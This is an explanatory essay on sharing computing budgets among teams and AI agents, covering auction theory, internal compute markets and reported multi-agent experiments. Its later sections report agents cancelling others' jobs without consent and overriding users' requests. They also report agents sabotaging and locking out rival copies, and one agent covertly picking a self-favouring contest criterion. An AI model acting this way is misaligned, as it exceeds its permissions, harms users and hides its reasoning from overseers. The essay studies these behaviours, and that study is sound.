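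A team has more room to help when a single agent performs poorly, but that doesn't guarantee it will. The single agent scored almost the same on command-line tasks as on financial analysis, yet a team with a lead scored 19% lower on the first and 81% higher on the second. Better models could make extra agents either less or more useful. Extra agents have less to add on tasks that one agent can already do, but the game experiment suggests that newer models can handle more shared work without conflicts.

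The right comparison also depends on what is scarce. Our research department has ten machine-hours, so it should ask which arrangement does the most with them. Tran and Kiela's results favour starting with one agent if the job is a chain of reasoning. A firm that must find flaws before tomorrow's release may care more about time than computing use, and 45 agents can search in parallel even if they find no more flaws per token than one agent would.

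Most of these experiments also assume that one agent could have all the information. In *Global Coherence*'s reanalysis, the full team scored 13.4 points higher than a single agent that lacked the specification, a much larger lead than it had over a fully informed one. In a mixed organisation, only one person may know about a recent change to an instrument. If a job requires that knowledge, there may be no fully informed single agent, and the organisation has to involve that person.

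## How can scarce resources be shared when participants may misreport what they need?

The one person who knows about a changed instrument may have reasons to keep quiet about it or exaggerate how much it matters. Similarly, a team leader requesting machine-hours can describe a routine rerun as urgent, and the head of the research department can't easily check. In the earlier request game, a charge on large requests would have restrained both teams, but it would also have penalised a team that really needed eight hours.

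Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for better rules. Its practitioners assume that participants will report whatever benefits them, and look for rules that produce good results anyway. Each participant has a private value for every possible allocation, meaning a value that nobody else can observe, and sends in a report of it, which may be false. A mechanism is a rule that turns the reports into an allocation and, often, payments. If participant i values allocation x at v_i(x) and pays p_i, its payoff is

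u_i = v_i(x) − p_i

Economists usually want a mechanism to have several properties at once:

- It is efficient if it picks the allocation with the highest total value.
- It is incentive-compatible if reporting the truth is each participant's best choice. In the strongest version, this holds whatever the others report.
- It is budget-balanced if the payments add up to zero, so that whatever some participants pay, others receive.
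- Participation is voluntary if nobody ends up worse off by joining in.

### Three jobs for ten hours

Suppose a third team has joined the department, and each team has one job for tonight. A job that gets fewer hours than it needs is worth nothing.

| Job | Hours needed | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

If the scheduler takes the most valuable job first, A gets six hours, neither of the others fits into the remaining four, and the department gets 12. Sorting by value per hour gives the same result. The best choice is to run B and C, which fill the ten hours exactly and are worth 17.

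| Rule | Value of finished jobs | What a team can do to get more |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 12 if A arrives first, 17 if B or C does | Submit early, even before the job is ready |
| Equal fixed quotas | 0, since 3⅓ hours finish no job | Nothing tonight |
| Ranking by the head | 12 or 17, depending on whether the head compares combinations | Exaggerate the job's importance |
| First-price auction | 12 or 17, depending on the bids | Bid less than the job is worth |

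Under first come, first served, participants don't report how much they value a resource, so they can't misreport it. The rule rewards speed, which favours AI agents over people. Quotas don't depend on reports either. Stokely, Winget and colleagues at Google (2009) wrote in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* that manual quotas work well in small, uniform computer systems. In large ones, the operator would need to know far too much about what each user needs, so some places have shortages while others have idle machines.

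Ranking relies on what the head knows, and much of that comes from the people who want the hours. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) points out that computing centres often let users mark jobs as high priority but have no automatic way to stop them from marking every job that way.

In a first-price auction, the winners pay what they bid, so exaggerating is expensive, but each team has a reason to bid too little. Suppose the scheduler picks the combination with the highest total bid, and team A bids 10. Team B bids only 3 because it expects C to bid 8, and team C bids only 2 because it expects B to bid 9. Their bids add up to 5, so A wins and the department gets 12 instead of 17.

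### Payments that reward honesty

Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a payment rule that removes the reason to underbid. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the scheduler chooses the jobs with the highest total bid, and each team then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

p_i = (the most the others could get without i) − (what the others get in the chosen allocation)

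Both amounts come from the other teams' bids. If all three teams bid honestly, the payments are as follows.

| Team | Most the others could get without it | What the others get | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 (B and C run) | 17 | 0 |
| B | 12 (A runs) | 8 | 4 |
| C | 12 (A runs) | 9 | 3 |

Team B gains 9 − 4 = 5, and Team C gains 8 − 3 = 5. Team A gets no hours and pays nothing.

Team B's bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays. While A bids 12 and C bids 8, Team B wins with any bid above 4 and pays 4, so bidding 20 would change nothing. If it bid 3, A would win the night and Team B would lose its gain of 5. If the job were worth only 3 to Team B, bidding 9 would win it at a price of 4, a loss of 1. Team A can't profit from misreporting either, because it would have to bid more than 17 to win and would then pay 17 for a job worth 12.

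The general argument takes one line. Substituting the payment into Team B's payoff gives

u_B = [v_B(x) + the others' bids for x] − (the most the others could get without B)

Team B cannot influence the last term. The scheduler chooses x to maximise Team B's bid plus the others' bids, so if Team B bids its true value, the scheduler maximises the expression in brackets. No other bid can give Team B more, whatever the others do.

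The same argument applies when a team lies about how many hours it needs. If Team B claims to need six, B and C no longer fit together and A wins. If B claims to need four, it may win a slot too short to finish the job.

The mechanism is hard to run with many jobs, because the scheduler has to find the exact best combination. The number of possible combinations grows from 8 with three jobs to more than a billion with 30. Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) note in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Schedulers can use approximate methods, but the mechanism then generally no longer guarantees honesty.

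### Partners and false names

VCG rewards honesty only for a participant acting alone. Suppose teams B and C agree to exaggerate and bid 12 each. The others then get 12 whether or not B takes part, because C's bid counts as 12, so B pays nothing. C pays nothing for the same reason. The agreement needs no enforcement, because as long as C bids 12, B pays nothing whatever it bids and so gains nothing by going back to 9.

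In this case the department still runs the best jobs and loses only the 7 credits. The result would be worse if B and C were really worth 5 and 4. The head would then want to run A, which is worth 12, but B and C would still win by bidding 12 each. They would pay nothing, and the department would run jobs worth only 9.

A single team can do the same without a partner by bidding under several names, which economists call false-name bidding. Suppose A faces one rival team with two 5-hour jobs that are worth 10 together. If the rival bids honestly, A wins and pays 10. If the rival instead enters each job under a separate name and bids 12 for each, its bids total 24 and it wins all ten hours. Each name pays 12 − 12 = 0, and the department gets work worth 10 instead of 12.

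Copied AI agents make both problems more pressing. A leader who wants to collude has to approach another leader, who might refuse or tell the head. Two copies of the same model with similar instructions could arrive at the same inflated bids separately, so banning messages between them may not prevent collusion. In one experiment with language-model sellers, prices rose above the competitive level even though the sellers could observe only each other's prices.

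False names also become easier to use. A person who wants to pose as two bidders needs a convincing second identity, while running a second copy of an AI agent takes only computing time. These arguments show that cheating takes less effort, but they aren't evidence of how often AI agents would try it.

A firm can defend against false names better than an open marketplace can, because it knows who works there. It can give each principal one account and make every AI agent bid through its principal's account. In the example, the rival's two jobs would then count as one bid of 10, and A would win. This would not stop two real teams from colluding. To detect that, the head would have to compare past bids with what the jobs turned out to be worth.

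### What no rule can achieve

VCG depends on payments. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a limit on what a group can do without them. Suppose a group chooses one of three or more options from its members' rankings alone, members may rank the options in any order, and every option could win. Then either the same member's favourite always wins, or some member can sometimes get a better result by misreporting.

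In a vote on which instrument to buy, a team whose favourite has no chance can vote for its second choice to keep out the one it likes least. The theorem matters most for shared decisions of this kind. Dividing hours is easier, because each team cares mainly about its own share and equal quotas give nobody a reason to lie. But equal quotas remove that reason only because they ignore what the teams need, and in the three-job example no job gets finished.

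A payment rule may need outside money to work. Suppose Team A already owns tonight's hours, which are worth 3 to it and 7 to Team B. Under VCG, Team B would pay 3 and Team A would receive 7, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 4. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no rule, VCG or otherwise, can guarantee that they trade exactly when a trade is worthwhile, take part willingly, have no reason to lie and need no outside money. Any real market has to give up at least one of these guarantees, and most give up some worthwhile trades.

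The three-job auction has the opposite problem, because it leaves the head with 7 credits. Returning them to the teams can remove the incentive to bid honestly. Suppose the head divides the proceeds equally among the three teams. If Team B bids honestly, it gets back 7/3, or about 2.3 credits. If it bids 5 instead of 9, B and C still win and Team B still pays 4, but Team C's payment rises from 3 to 7. This raises the proceeds to 11 and Team B's share to about 3.7. The head can avoid this by spending the money on something that doesn't depend on the bids, but then the teams as a group are poorer.

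### Credits, budgets and values inside an organisation

Few firms would let their teams bid for machines with their own money, and most internal markets use credits instead. In *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues list several ways credits fail. Heavy users run out, other users hoard them or leave with some unspent, and every newcomer's starting allowance adds to inflation. Shneidman and colleagues suggest using real money, but admit that researchers would dislike losing a machine to a richer group.

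If credits are too plentiful, everyone bids the maximum and the bids carry no information. AuYoung and colleagues therefore argue that a currency has to be "real enough" for people to prefer saving it to wasting it. Their system redistributed what the winners paid, which rewarded people who stayed away at busy times, and taxed large savings so that nobody could hoard credits indefinitely.

Unequal budgets distort the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose Team B has only 3 credits left and the scheduler rejects any bid a team couldn't pay. Team B bids 3 for a job worth 9, so the bids for B and C add up to 11 and A wins with 12. The department loses 5 units of value because of how the head distributed credits last month. Sometimes the head intends this, and gives a safety team more credits so that its work will usually win. But the highest bid then no longer reliably shows which job is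 most valuable, because a credit is worth less to a team that has plenty of them.

People may also not know how much a resource is worth to them. Shneidman and colleagues ask what four hours of processor time are worth to a researcher a week before a conference deadline. Users must also forecast how long a job will take. If they request too little time, the job fails, and if they request too much, they are more likely to lose the auction. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* reports that some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of an auction, and it proposes a "buy-it-now" option that lets them secure machines immediately at a higher price.

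VCG gives a bidder a reason to be honest with the scheduler, but it gives an AI agent that bids for a leader no reason to be honest about what the leader wants. Suppose job B is worth only 3 to its leader, but the team's agent tries to finish as many jobs as possible and bids 9. The agent wins and pays 4, so the leader loses 1, and the department runs jobs worth 3 + 8 = 11 instead of A, which is worth 12. No payment rule can detect this, because the scheduler would receive the same bid from an agent whose leader valued the job at 9. The leader could require approval for bids above a set limit, but checking every bid would use up the attention the agent was supposed to save.

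### Markets in computer time

Organisations have sold computer time internally for almost as long as computers have been shared. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) described an auction in which the price rose and fell with demand. The organisers could still favour important projects by controlling users' relative priority. The auction also avoided the swings in use that came with monthly allowances. AuYoung and colleagues, who identify the computer as Harvard's PDP-1, know of no earlier market of this kind.

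Other proposals for automated pricing appeared in the late 1960s, but interest soon faded. According to Shneidman and colleagues, the schemes were too complex for the benefit they brought, because a shared machine usually belonged to a single organisation whose users were willing to cooperate. The idea kept returning, and in 1988 *Incentive Engineering* proposed that programs should rent processor time by auction, at prices that would vary between machines and from moment to moment.

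Mirage, built by Ng and colleagues, shows how people behave in a real market of this kind. It sold time on 148 wireless sensors at Intel Research for a virtual currency. In its first four months, from December 2004, it received 322 bids and allocated 312,148 sensor-hours to 11 research projects. Every hour, an auction program sorted the bids by value per sensor-hour, accepted as many as would fit, starting with the highest, and charged the winners what they had bid. Ng and colleagues knew that users could profit by bidding dishonestly under these rules, and wanted to find out whether they would.

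They did, in several ways:

- Some users looked at the other bids, found little competition and offered only 1 or 2 credits.
- In theory, they would have raised their offers when rivals appeared. In practice, people bid once and perhaps changed the bid once, so the auction could close on bids that were far too low.
- Near a conference deadline, all the sensors were taken for the next 72 hours, and new hours came up for sale one at a time. Someone who asked for 16 hours could be served before someone who needed 32, however much the longer job was worth. Others copied the trick with still shorter requests, until winning requests were down to 2 hours.
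- One user split a large request into three smaller ones.

The last case resembles the failure in the three-job example. A rival had bid 1,590 credits for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 per sensor-hour. (The paper prints 0.0512, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) The user wanted the same 97 sensors for 4 hours. The user bid 130 credits for just 40 of them, or 0.81 per sensor-hour, so the program accepted that bid first. That left 57 sensors, too few for the rival, and the user got them with bids of 5 and 1 credits. In total the user paid 136 credits, or about 0.35 per sensor-hour, and beat a rival who had offered more per sensor-hour.

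Ng and colleagues stopped the race towards short requests by hiding the bids and selling hours further ahead, but the splitting trick appeared within days. They then planned to replace the sorting program with one that compares combinations of bids, which would remove the weakness the trick relied on.

Mirage also produced evidence in favour of markets. The sensors were heavily used before deadlines, and bids per sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than 10,000. If users' needs really differ that much, a queue or an equal quota wastes a lot. But the bids are an unreliable measure of those needs because they came from the same users who were manipulating the auction.

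### Google's internal auctions

Stokely and colleagues tried a market on a larger scale. They gave engineering teams at Google budgets of internal dollars and ran six experimental auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, such as processors or disk space in a particular cluster of machines. They ruled out VCG because it generally takes too much computing and charges different prices for the same thing, as in the three-job example, where Team B pays 4 for its five hours and Team C pays 3.

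They used a clock auction instead. Each resource has a starting price, set higher where machines are already crowded. A program adds up what everyone would buy at the current prices, raises the price of anything for which demand exceeds supply, and repeats until nothing is oversubscribed. All buyers of a resource then pay the same price per unit. Each team submits one bid stating the most it would pay, and the program then runs the rounds automatically.

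The method is quick, but it does not look for the most valuable allocation, as Stokely and colleagues acknowledge. It would do badly on the three jobs. At 1.6 per hour, all three teams still want their hours, 16 in total. Just above 1.6, Team C drops out, but A and B still want 11. Just above 1.8, Team B drops out too, and the auction ends with A alone and four hours idle. No single hourly price would leave only B and C in the auction, because A drops out only above 2 and B will pay no more than 1.8. With a hundred bidders and far more machines, a few idle hours should matter much less.

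Several teams moved to less crowded clusters, as the prices encouraged them to. Others paid a large premium to stay because moving their software would have cost more. A central planner would have struggled to find out which teams had high moving costs. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall use of the machines.

They call the results preliminary, and there was no comparison group. The higher starting prices in crowded clusters could also explain some of the movement, even without any bidding. In the last of the three auctions for which they published figures, the typical winning bid differed from the final price by about 0.1%. If teams had bid the most they were willing to pay, many of those bids should have been well above the final price. Teams probably checked the provisional prices, which they could see while bidding was open, and bid close to them.

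Some teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Google responded by redesigning its internal budgets to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates. The prices were meant to prevent those habits, so managers still had to oversee the market.

In *Google employees are now competing with Anthropic and Meta*, Molla relays a Bloomberg report that Google's researchers are competing with paying customers for the company's chips. In such a firm, internal credits may show which team wants a chip most, but they leave out how much an outside customer would have paid for it, which is part of the cost of using it internally.

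### Equal budgets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, because people with better AI agents might otherwise get more of everything. The users' agents would then bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair distribution. The auction's result should pass an "envy test", which means that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover money to their own.

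VCG can fail this test. Team B paid 4 for five hours and would rather have had Team C's five hours for 3. A clock auction avoids that kind of envy because everyone pays the same price, but in the three-job example the work it finishes is worth less. Tomašev and colleagues accept that fairness can reduce total value.

Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they expect such assistants to bid more cleverly too. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to be heard. To stop one person from claiming several budgets, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Some versions rely on other people vouching for the holder, and others on an iris scan. The paper proposes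 such an auction but does not test whether it would work.

### Grants instead of bids

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) make AI agents compete for computing time through grants and peer review. They distrust bidding because, in the studies they cite, markets of language-model agents favoured speed over quality and encouraged collusion. In their system, Research City, a few hundred AI agents act as principal investigators and direct groups of other agents, for a total of about ten thousand. One person, the "mayor", controls the supply of computing time but assigns no tasks.

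The mayor publishes a call with a topic, a budget and a time limit. Each investigator that receives it either submits a proposal or explains why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges independently score every proposal, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. The best proposals get grants, and unspent credit returns to the pool.

By the time Asaria and colleagues wrote, the agents had filed about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. One lab of AI agents, responding to a call to improve the training of language models, reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs in the system tested the underlying claim and did not all agree. No outside reviewers had assessed the papers. Asaria and colleagues had not yet compared their system with a central planner or unorganised agents given the same computing budget. The result therefore shows that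 the grant process can run, but not that it allocates computing time better than a simpler rule would.

In terms of mechanism design, the main weakness is that applicants give up almost nothing to submit a proposal. A bidder who exaggerates may have to pay for it, whereas an applicant who exaggerates risks only a low score. One small call drew nearly a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number from each lab or screening them before full review, but do not decide which would be best. A limit per lab works only if nobody can create new labs at will, so it has the same weakness as an auction where bidders can use false names.

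The judges also see only what applicants tell them. In one funded project, an agent looked through the jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Applicants and judges never exchange messages, which removes the most obvious way to collude, but every lab still uses the same computers.

### Who counts as a participant?

Every rule so far begins with a list of participants, which is usually obvious when they are people. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that familiar institutions such as auctions and contracts rest on hidden assumptions about their members, for instance that a skill belongs to one lasting person who learned it and cannot copy it. If AI agents break those assumptions, designers should search the space of possible institutions. Gurney and Morstatter describe each institution by features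 including which positions exist, who has which rights and duties, how information travels and how accounts are settled.

A simulation compared three sets of rules for copying an AI supplier's planning skill. It had 16 suppliers, an exact copy of each one's skill, and 64 route-planning tasks that competed for four computing slots. Under the first set of rules, every copy became a new supplier with its own account. Under the second, the original supplier kept the account and licensed the skill to temporary workers that disappeared after each task. Under the third, a copy became a successor that had its own account but shared its family's duties. The technical work was identical in all three versions, and all 64 tasks succeeded, but the rules changed who owned the skill, who owed the work and who got paid.

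Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation shows nothing about incentives or efficiency. It is useful for a mixed organisation because it raises the question, before any auction begins, of whether a copied agent counts as a new bidder. Under the first set of rules, anyone who copies an agent also creates a new bidder, which is all that false-name bidding requires. Under the second, copying adds workers but no bidders, as in a firm that gives each principal a single account.

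## What happens when different people's agents draw on the same resource?

Giving each principal one account settles who may bid, but many workplaces don't hold auctions. Each employee's AI agent starts spending from the same computing budget or booking slots in the same calendar, and the agents have to resolve any clashes themselves. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well agents do this. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a token budget, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, groups sharing a food order or travel booking, and programmers sharing a software release queue.

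Scripts or a language model, rather than real people, supplied the users' messages, so the results concern AI agents that serve different principals and don't show how employees would react. The researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every setting.

Each scenario compared three arrangements. In the first, all users shared one agent. In the other two, each user had a separate agent, and these agents either could message one another (a peer-to-peer team) or could not (a silent team). The table gives average scores for the two Claude models, in per cent.

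| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, peer-to-peer team | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Group order or booking | Orders that honour one user's special request | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |
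| Release queue | Value of changes released, relative to the best plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |

The teams did worse in every row, but for different reasons, and a remedy that worked in one setting often failed in another.

### Nobody decides what to drop

In the budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to look after a set of overnight jobs. In one scenario, Nadia's 40 tests for Monday's launch review need 72 million tokens. Viktor's ten experiments for a paper need 54 million, and the later ones matter less. Omar's 40 routine checks need 72 million, and he is willing to lose some. Rosa's project needs 90 million and can wait until Friday. Together the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

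The jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent steps in, they together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after just over five hours, before any job has finished. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would fit into 99 million tokens, but only if somebody stops the other 47 jobs early.

Silent teams rarely managed this. Across the 25 budget scenarios, they reached 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messaging helped, but in large teams most agents did nothing. The share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Agents that did nothing still used up the budget. A statistical analysis linked the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. The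 larger teams also had different scenarios, so this association doesn't prove the cause.

Some agents went to the other extreme. The system let any agent cancel anyone's job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped colleagues' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, which makes sense when most jobs have to stop. A user whose job disappeared overnight might still object, even if the group gained. (Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.)

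With Opus 5, the single shared agent beat the peer-to-peer team in all 22 scenarios that produced usable data, but with Qwen3.8-max it won only 18 of 25.

To fix this, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it only gave advice. Both versions raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single shared agent, but groups of sixteen did not.

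That last comparison gave the lead an advantage, because the lead was told to spend the budget where it did the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares, while the shared agent was told to do its best for everyone. A shared agent with the lead's instructions might have matched it. The Sonnet 5 results are also incomplete, because technical errors spoiled more than half of the four-user runs with most versions of the lead.

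### A lead without priorities

The release queue shows that having a lead is not enough. Four users each want faulty software repaired and released before a deadline. Every repair must pass automatic tests before release, and their agents share one or two test machines. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the tests need 130 minutes but only 105 remain, so the best plan drops one repair from the start.

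Peer-to-peer teams seldom planned this way. Among pairs of released repairs, the more valuable one went first in only 19% to 49% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for the single shared agent. In the hardest scenario, teams reached 65% of the best plan's score with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a lead without further guidance lowered these figures to 38% and 44%.

Stating the priorities helped much more. Opus 5 agents given the release manager's order of importance reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95% once they were also told that the last repair on the list was cut for the night, but the same instruction lowered Opus 5 to 83%. With a lead, the order and an explicit cut, the two models reached 95% and 96%. Each figure comes from at most five runs, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

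The shared agent reached 79% in this scenario without seeing the manager's order. So stated priorities work partly because the manager gives the agents an answer they would otherwise have to find. This requires a manager who knows the answer, and the head of our research department may not.

### Agents that know enough but don't act

The clinic is fully booked, and urgent patients call throughout the morning. To get one seen in time, an agent has to give them a routine patient's slot and then rebook that patient. In the peer-to-peer team, each caller has a separate agent, so one clinic has between 17 and 52 agents.

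In half of the 24 scenarios, the patient explains everything in one call, while in the rest the facts are scattered. In one of these, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks only to move next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls about her inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions that her father has just started an antibiotic. Under the clinic advice on his record, he should have a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he needs an appointment today.

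| Model | Scattered facts: shared agent | Scattered facts: team | Facts in one call: shared agent | Facts in one call: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

Having the facts about a patient split between agents explains most of the gap for the GPT models but not for Opus 5, whose teams did just as poorly when each patient told one agent everything. Even when the facts were split, at least one Opus 5 agent had all of them by the end of the morning for 80% of the patients the team missed. In 57% of cases, the agent that last dealt with the patient already had all the facts. That agent usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet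 5 agents more often offered the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department, and missing information mattered more for them.

Direct messages didn't solve this. Silent teams, which could still read and write shared patient notes, did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams scored 81.0% and peer-to-peer teams 69.5% on the runs that both kinds of team completed. Paliskara and colleagues do not establish why, but a shared record may be enough when the main problem is getting agents to act.

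The most effective set of explicit procedures raised team scores above the shared agent's. It required agents to check today's booked appointments before offering an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Over all 24 scenarios, team scores rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent, and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, compared with 74.2%.

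The shared agent did not receive the new procedures, so this does not show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed shared agent. The score also covers only urgent patients and the people displaced for them, so it would not show whether stricter rules led agents to move appointments for callers who could have waited. Before relying on such rules, a clinic would need to test them on a morning with many worried but healthy callers.

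### Messages that arrive too late

In the group orders, one user's request affects what everyone else can have. Darius, who has coeliac disease, shares a $92 dinner budget with three colleagues. His notes ask the group not to buy him the expensive certified gluten-free meal, because two plain gluten-free side dishes will do. With those side dishes, the order comes to $91.90 and everyone else gets a proper dinner.

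In teams that placed an order or made a booking, the special request was sent to the agent responsible in 94% to 99% of runs, but it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering or booking in only 47% to 67%. In this system, messages reach an agent only when its current turn ends, so an agent could pay mid-turn before reading them. The final order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in the agent's context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

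Agents also changed one another's entries. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the special request, such as adding a dish the user had declined. Another Claude model, acting as judge, flagged an unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. The study doesn't show that either behaviour caused the poor results.

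House rules against checking out early or editing other people's items raised the Claude teams' success rate from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. Both rates were still well below the shared agent's, and most runs still contained a harmful edit.

The researchers then reran team episodes that had failed. Such reruns need a control, because nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed.

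| Change on the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| As above, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Allowing only a lead to pay achieved almost nothing, presumably because a lead can also pay before reading its messages. The check on unread messages addresses that fault directly, but only someone who controls the platform can install it. It also ensures only that the request is in the agent's context, and agents often failed to honour the request even when it was there.

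### When is one shared agent an option?

A shared agent starts with an advantage over separate agents because it receives every request. However, every user has to accept the same agent. Two teams in one firm might, but rival companies and patients with private medical histories often would not.

A better outcome for the group isn't necessarily better for every member. In the budget example, the plan that finishes Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's gives Omar and Rosa nothing. They said they could accept that, but a leader with an important project might prefer a separate agent that competes for budget on the project's behalf, even if the department does worse overall. This is the same conflict as in the request game, and a better average score doesn't remove it.

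The selection of scenarios may also favour the shared agent. During development, the researchers screened the clinic scenarios to check that a shared agent running on Sonnet 5 could reach 80%. This ensured that the task was feasible but may have excluded cases that suit teams. In the budget and release settings, the researchers assigned the value of each job themselves, but rescoring the runs with other values in the same order of priority changed few of the winners.

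Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Independent checks would be particularly useful because Lampinen works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supported the research through its fellowship programme. But they will be expensive, since running each scenario once with an Opus 5 peer-to-peer team processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

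### Instructions that cannot all be carried out

The users in these scenarios could have compromised, but Anthropic ruled that out in an experiment published in August 2026. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one server program, each in a different programming language. Only one version could be used, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours.

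With every model tested, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes by disguising it, and in many runs one agent ended the dispute by locking the others out. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But sometimes one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in before the truce, so the figure overstates how peaceful the runs were.

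In the successful truces, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They removed the harmful programs they had installed, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead devised a contest to be won by the language that produced the fastest or otherwise best-performing program. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and in its written reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing a measure for that reason. It won, and the other two gave up.

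A contest does less damage than sabotage, but an agent that helps choose the criterion can skew the result without misreporting anything. The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that no user had approved. A firm would sensibly look for such a clash before the agents start, when one person can choose the language.

### When does repetition make restraint worthwhile?

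The two teams in the research department play the request game every night, so each can respond to what the other did on earlier nights. A team earns 5 when both request five hours, 3 when both request eight, and 7 when it alone requests eight.

Let δ be the weight a team gives to the next night's payoff relative to tonight's. It reflects both the chance that the game continues and how much the team cares about later results. Suppose each team requests five hours until the other requests eight, and from then on always requests eight. A team that keeps to five earns

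5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ)

A team that requests eight tonight earns 7 once and 3 on every later night:

7 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 7 + 3δ / (1 − δ)

Restraint is worthwhile if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 5 ≥ 7 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (7 − 5) / (7 − 3) = 0.5

Restraint is worth more than breaking the agreement at a weight of 0.8 (25 versus 19), but less at a weight of 0.4 (about 8.3 versus 9).

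Permanent punishment is harsh because the department would lose 4 units every night after a single justified eight-hour request. Copying the other team's previous request works at the same weight of 0.5 and lets a team that broke the agreement recover. That team can return to five hours, receive a payoff of 1 for one night while the other team copies its earlier eight-hour request, and then receive 5 again.

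The calculation assumes that each team sees the other's request by the next night. If the other team could respond only after two nights, a team that cheated would earn 7 on both nights, and the condition would become δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ would have to be at least about 0.71. If both teams know which night is the last, neither has a reason for restraint on that night. Neither then has a reason for restraint on the night before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night.

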